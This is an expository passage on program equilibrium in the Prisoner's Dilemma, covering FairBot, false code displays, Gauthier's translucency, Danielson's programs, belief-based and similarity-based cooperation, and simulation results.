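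The last set also includes CIMCIC and DIMDID, which defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects". With these programs added, every population again reached full cooperation. CIMCIC takes the same action as FairBot(k) against each of the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against it. CIMCIC survived alongside FairBot(k) in every run, so a second proof-based cooperator made the population less vulnerable to an opponent that defects against only one of them.

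Among the original eight programs, the outcomes of FairBot(k)'s matches against DBot and EBot depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. The main results assume that the proofs FairBot(k) needs are too long, so it defects and gets 3 points from each program. If the proofs are short enough, both matches end in mutual cooperation and FairBot(k) gets 2 points from each. There are then two more partially cooperative equilibria, but no population settled at either. Of the 1,000 simulated populations, 959 reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

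## What happens when the other program can be read only in part

In every match so far, FairBot could read the full code that its opponent ran. If an opponent can hide part of its program or show a false one, FairBot may cooperate with a defector even though its proof is correct.

### Showing one program and running another

Suppose a player can show FairBot the code of CooperateBot and then run DefectBot. FairBot cooperates because it proves that CooperateBot would cooperate with it. DefectBot defects, so the outcome is (C,D), and FairBot gets −1 while its opponent gets 3.

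The sentence that FairBot proved is true, so a larger k, a stronger proof system or a more reliable proof checker wouldn't help. FairBot's protection also depends on the program it read being the one that will run. PA can't prove this, because it is a fact about a particular computer and PA can only prove facts about numbers. JustBot had a similar problem, since its proof was correct but was about a different match.

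FairBot can't solve this by requesting more of its opponent's code, because that code may be false too. It needs some other assurance that the code is genuine. Tennenholtz's players get this assurance from the computer that runs their files, but they then have to trust whoever operates that computer.

An imperfect check may be enough to remove the incentive to lie. Suppose an inspector exposes a false display with probability v, and FairBot defects against anyone the inspector exposes. A liar then averages 3(1 − v), while a player who honestly submits FairBot gets 2 from another FairBot, so lying gains nothing if v is at least 1/3. But FairBot loses a point to every liar the inspector misses, so it can still be exploited.

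### Gauthier's condition

The philosopher David Gauthier studied a similar problem for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His *constrained maximisers* cooperate with those they recognise as like themselves, and his *straightforward maximisers* defect whenever that pays. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the former are conditional cooperators and the latter are defectors. Gauthier calls people "translucent" because others can see their dispositions only imperfectly.

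Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A defector fools a conditional cooperator with probability q. The payoffs are:

| | Meets a conditional cooperator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | R with probability p, otherwise P | S with probability q, otherwise P |
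| **Defector** | T with probability q, otherwise P | P |

A conditional cooperator therefore averages

P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S),

and a defector averages

P + rq(T − P).

The first is larger than the second when

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P)).

The first term on the right comes from what defectors gain by fooling conditional cooperators, and the second from what conditional cooperators lose to defectors. With the payoffs used here, the right-hand side is 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r):

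| Share of conditional cooperators (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 50% | 2 |
| Nearly 100% | 1.5 |

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they have to be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a defector.

For FairBots that can read the code that actually runs, p is 1 and q is 0, so they do better than defectors at any positive share, as we saw in the previous section. When q is above 0, conditional cooperators need a share of more than q/(2(p − q)). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 6.25%.

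Tit-for-tat needs exactly the same share to spread among constant defectors if its discount factor is 1 − q/p, which is 8/9 in this example. Over a long match, tit-for-tat can make up for its first-round loss. A translucent player has only one round with each opponent, but a defector fools it only some of the time.

### Criticisms of Gauthier's argument

Gauthier assumes that two conditional cooperators either recognise each other or both defect. But one may recognise the other without being recognised, and then cooperate while the other defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, and discusses what values the translucency parameters can take.

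With the payoffs used here, one-sided recognition does no harm on average, because the player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other gains 3. If each player independently recognises the other with probability p, each averages 3p − p = 2p points. Gauthier's formula gives the same average.

Franssen mainly objects that the argument may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of people who just follow rules. Gauthier's condition treats r as fixed, but if everyone chooses a disposition, r depends on what they choose. If everyone else defects and q is above 0, the first conditional cooperator averages −q while a defector gets 0, so nobody wants to go first. If everyone is already a conditional cooperator and p/q is at least 3/2, nobody gains by becoming a defector. So Gauthier's condition can explain why conditional cooperation lasts once it is common, but not why rational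 players would start to adopt it.

Another objection is that a player may have reason to defect when the time comes to act. Suppose I have convinced you that I will cooperate if you do, and you are about to cooperate. I can now get 3 by defecting, or 2 by doing what I said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the problem in terms of intentions: why expect a player to carry out an intention when ignoring it would give a higher payoff?

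MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's answer. Being disposed to cooperate with similar people gives a person the highest payoff they can realistically get, so it is rational to acquire this disposition and then to act on it. On the classical view, however, an action is rational only if the action itself gives the highest payoff, so a useful disposition can lead to irrational actions. Gauthier later gave up the idea that rational people cooperate by constraining the pursuit of their own utility.

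### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson asks which players one should build, rather than what a given player should do. His players are computer programs that can read and run each other. This avoids the problem of carrying out an intention. A programmer might prefer to defect once the other program is committed to cooperating, but can't change the code after submitting it.

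Danielson favours *reciprocal cooperation*. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates if its opponent would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. Otherwise it defects. Like PrudentBot, it defects against CooperateBot, which would cooperate either way, and gets 3.

The outcome is harder to determine when both players use such rules. Nigel Howard, an early student of conditional strategies, dealt with this by arranging the rules in a hierarchy. The first player chooses a rule for responding to the second player's action, such as imitating it, and the second chooses a rule for responding to that rule. They can cooperate in equilibrium if the first imitates and the second cooperates only with an imitator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the second player's rule amounts to reciprocal cooperation. But the hierarchy doesn't determine which player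 should imitate.

Danielson's programs don't have to fit into the hierarchy, but they can get stuck. Suppose one program is written to match its opponent's action and the other to do the opposite. No pair of actions satisfies both rules, and if the programs run each other, they may never produce an answer. FairBot(k) avoids this problem because its search is finite, but like Danielson's programs, it must read its opponent's code.

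### A version of FairBot that acts on beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues combine proof search with partial information. In their model, a program receives a *belief* instead of its opponent's code. The belief is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each, and a *transparency map* determines which belief each submitted program produces. The belief gives the actual opponent a probability of 1 under full transparency and is the same for every opponent when there is no transparency.

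The threshold version of FairBot(k) has a second setting, α, which measures its caution:

```
ThresholdFairBot(k, α)(belief):
    total = 0
    for each program X in the belief:
        if a proof of at most k symbols shows that X cooperates
           when it is certain that it faces ThresholdFairBot(k, α):
            add X's probability to total
    if total is at least α:
        return C
    else:
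        return D
```

Suppose α is 0.8, and the belief assigns 85% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. ThresholdFairBot can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so the total is 0.85, which is above α, and ThresholdFairBot cooperates. If the opponent is actually DefectBot, ThresholdFairBot gets −1, even though its proof about CooperateBot is correct.

A proof about the actual opponent might not be enough either. The proof shows what the opponent does when it is certain that it faces ThresholdFairBot, but the opponent also receives only a belief about which program it faces. For example, a second ThresholdFairBot defects if its belief gives provable cooperators a total probability of only 70%, even though the first has correctly proved that the second would cooperate if it were certain.

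Setting α to 1 rules out the first mistake if the belief always gives the actual opponent some probability. ThresholdFairBot then cooperates only if it has a proof for every program in the belief, including the actual opponent. But that opponent may still be uncertain and defect.

### When nobody can detect a defection

A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its program's action without changing the belief that the other player's program receives. More precisely, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and either action, there is another program that takes that action on that belief and gives the other player's program the same belief as the original does.

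Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection:

1. Suppose player 2 cooperates in such an equilibrium.
2. Player 1 can switch to a program that defects but produces the same belief, so player 2 still cooperates.
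3. Player 1 gets 3 from this switch. It would gain nothing by switching only if it was already defecting and getting 3.
4. So player 1 must already be defecting. But then player 2 gets −1, and by the same argument it could switch to defection unnoticed and get 0. So player 2 doesn't cooperate in equilibrium after all.

The same is true if the players are swapped, so both defect. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium under any transparency map, so mutual defection is always possible.

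In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reading code no longer supports full cooperation if even one player can deviate undetectably, for example by displaying any code while running any other code. That player defects in every equilibrium without randomisation, because it can switch to defection without affecting the other player's action. The other player would get −1 by cooperating and can get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too.

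Tests don't solve this problem if a player knows which tests its program will face, because the program can cooperate on those inputs and defect on all others. Tests deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real game, as with ε-grounded Fair Bot's simulations.

Undetectable deviations also limit how much a transparency map can reveal, because every group of programs that produce the same belief must contain at least two programs, one for each action. With eight possible programs, the map can therefore produce at most four different beliefs. If it produces a different belief for every program, nobody has undetectable deviations. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that cooperation is possible, because that also depends on how the available programs use their beliefs.

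### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested threshold versions of the eight programs from their earlier simulations. Within each test, every program had the same α. They generated the beliefs by measuring how much the programs differ from one another, in two ways:

- The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which two programs take different actions.
- The syntactic measure counts how many changes turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other, relative to the size of the larger program.

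A belief assigns the most probability to the actual opponent and less to programs that differ more from it. A random draw from the belief removes, on average, a share t of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and t is called the transparency level. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so at t = 0.5 the draw provides 1.5 bits.

For each α, the table shows the lowest t at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, in steps of 0.01:

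| α | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. For example, with α = 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47, but every population reached full cooperation at t = 0.48.

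More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. With α = 1, they needed full transparency (t = 1), because at any lower t every belief assigns DefectBot at least a small probability. ThresholdFairBot can't prove that DefectBot cooperates, so the total probability it assigns to programs it can prove will cooperate stays below 1.

Below the thresholds, nearly every population ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of t under the behavioural measure, such as 0.34 to 0.37 with α = 0.9. There, populations cycled among threshold versions of CupodBot, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and about 20% of matches ended in mutual cooperation.

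As in the earlier simulations, these results assume that FairBot(k) can't find the proofs it needs against DBot and EBot. If it can, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. For the more cautious programs, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium in some separate ranges of low transparency.

The thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs as well as on how much information the beliefs contain. Even at low transparency, each of the eight programs produces a slightly different belief. A program could therefore recognise its own copy if it cooperated only on the exact belief that the copy produces, much as CliqueBot does by comparing code. Two such programs would be in a cooperative equilibrium at any t above 0. The threshold programs can't do this because they only add up the probabilities of certain programs and compare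 the total with α.

### Programs that see only how alike they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that receive even less information. Each receives one number that measures how different the two programs are, possibly with random error. A program might cooperate if this number is at most a threshold θ and defect otherwise.

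Suppose the players choose only their thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. Each program receives the difference between them, plus its own random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the true difference is 0 and neither program receives a number above 1, so both cooperate and get a payoff of 2.

Now suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by x, where x is at most 1/2, so that it defects more often. Its own program sees x plus the error and cooperates if this is at most 1 − x, which happens with probability 1 − 2x. Player 2's program also sees a difference of x plus an error and cooperates with probability 1 − x. Player 1 now averages

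3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x.

Player 1 loses x points by lowering its threshold below 1. Lowering it further doesn't help either, because player 1 then always defects and player 2 cooperates less and less. Raising the threshold above 1 makes player 2 cooperate less often without making player 1 defect more. The players are therefore in equilibrium when both use a threshold of 1.

These programs can still be exploited. If player 1 sets its threshold to 1/2, it always defects, while player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages −0.5. Player 1 would have got 2 by keeping its threshold at 1, so the equilibrium holds, but player 2 isn't safe from a player who ignores this incentive.

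Any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 also form an equilibrium. With thresholds of 0.3, both players cooperate 30% of the time and get an average payoff of 0.6. If both thresholds are 0 or below, the players always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

The distribution of the errors also matters. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a player who cooperates still loses 1 point but gives the other player only 2 instead of 3. In equilibrium, the players choose the same threshold, no higher than the centre of the curve, so each cooperates at most half the time.

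With the right measure of difference, a single number can support the same range of outcomes as full access to code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting using a measure with only two values, 0 and 1. It is 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 if either submits something else. The agreed programs play the agreed strategies if the measure is 0 and punish the other player if it is 1, as Tennenholtz's programs do after comparing source code. If the measure never changes, the programs learn nothing from it, and the equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game.

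This folk theorem also allows unequal outcomes, in which one player always cooperates and the other sometimes defects. A more natural measure rules these out among the best equilibria, meaning those that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other. Both players get the same payoff in all of these if the measure treats them alike, gives its lowest values to identical programs, and reveals nothing more once two programs are different enough. The game must also be symmetric, with each action adding a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. If one player got less, it could do better by copying the other's program. For such games, this helps with dividing the gains from cooperation, which FairBot leaves open.

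Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which actions can be partly cooperative. Each player received −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. The networks took turns adjusting to each other.

None of the 26 pairs that started from random settings learned to cooperate. In another 28 pairs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. After the networks had adjusted to each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated to some extent. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average. The adjustment reduced cooperation, since the networks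 had cooperated almost fully before it.
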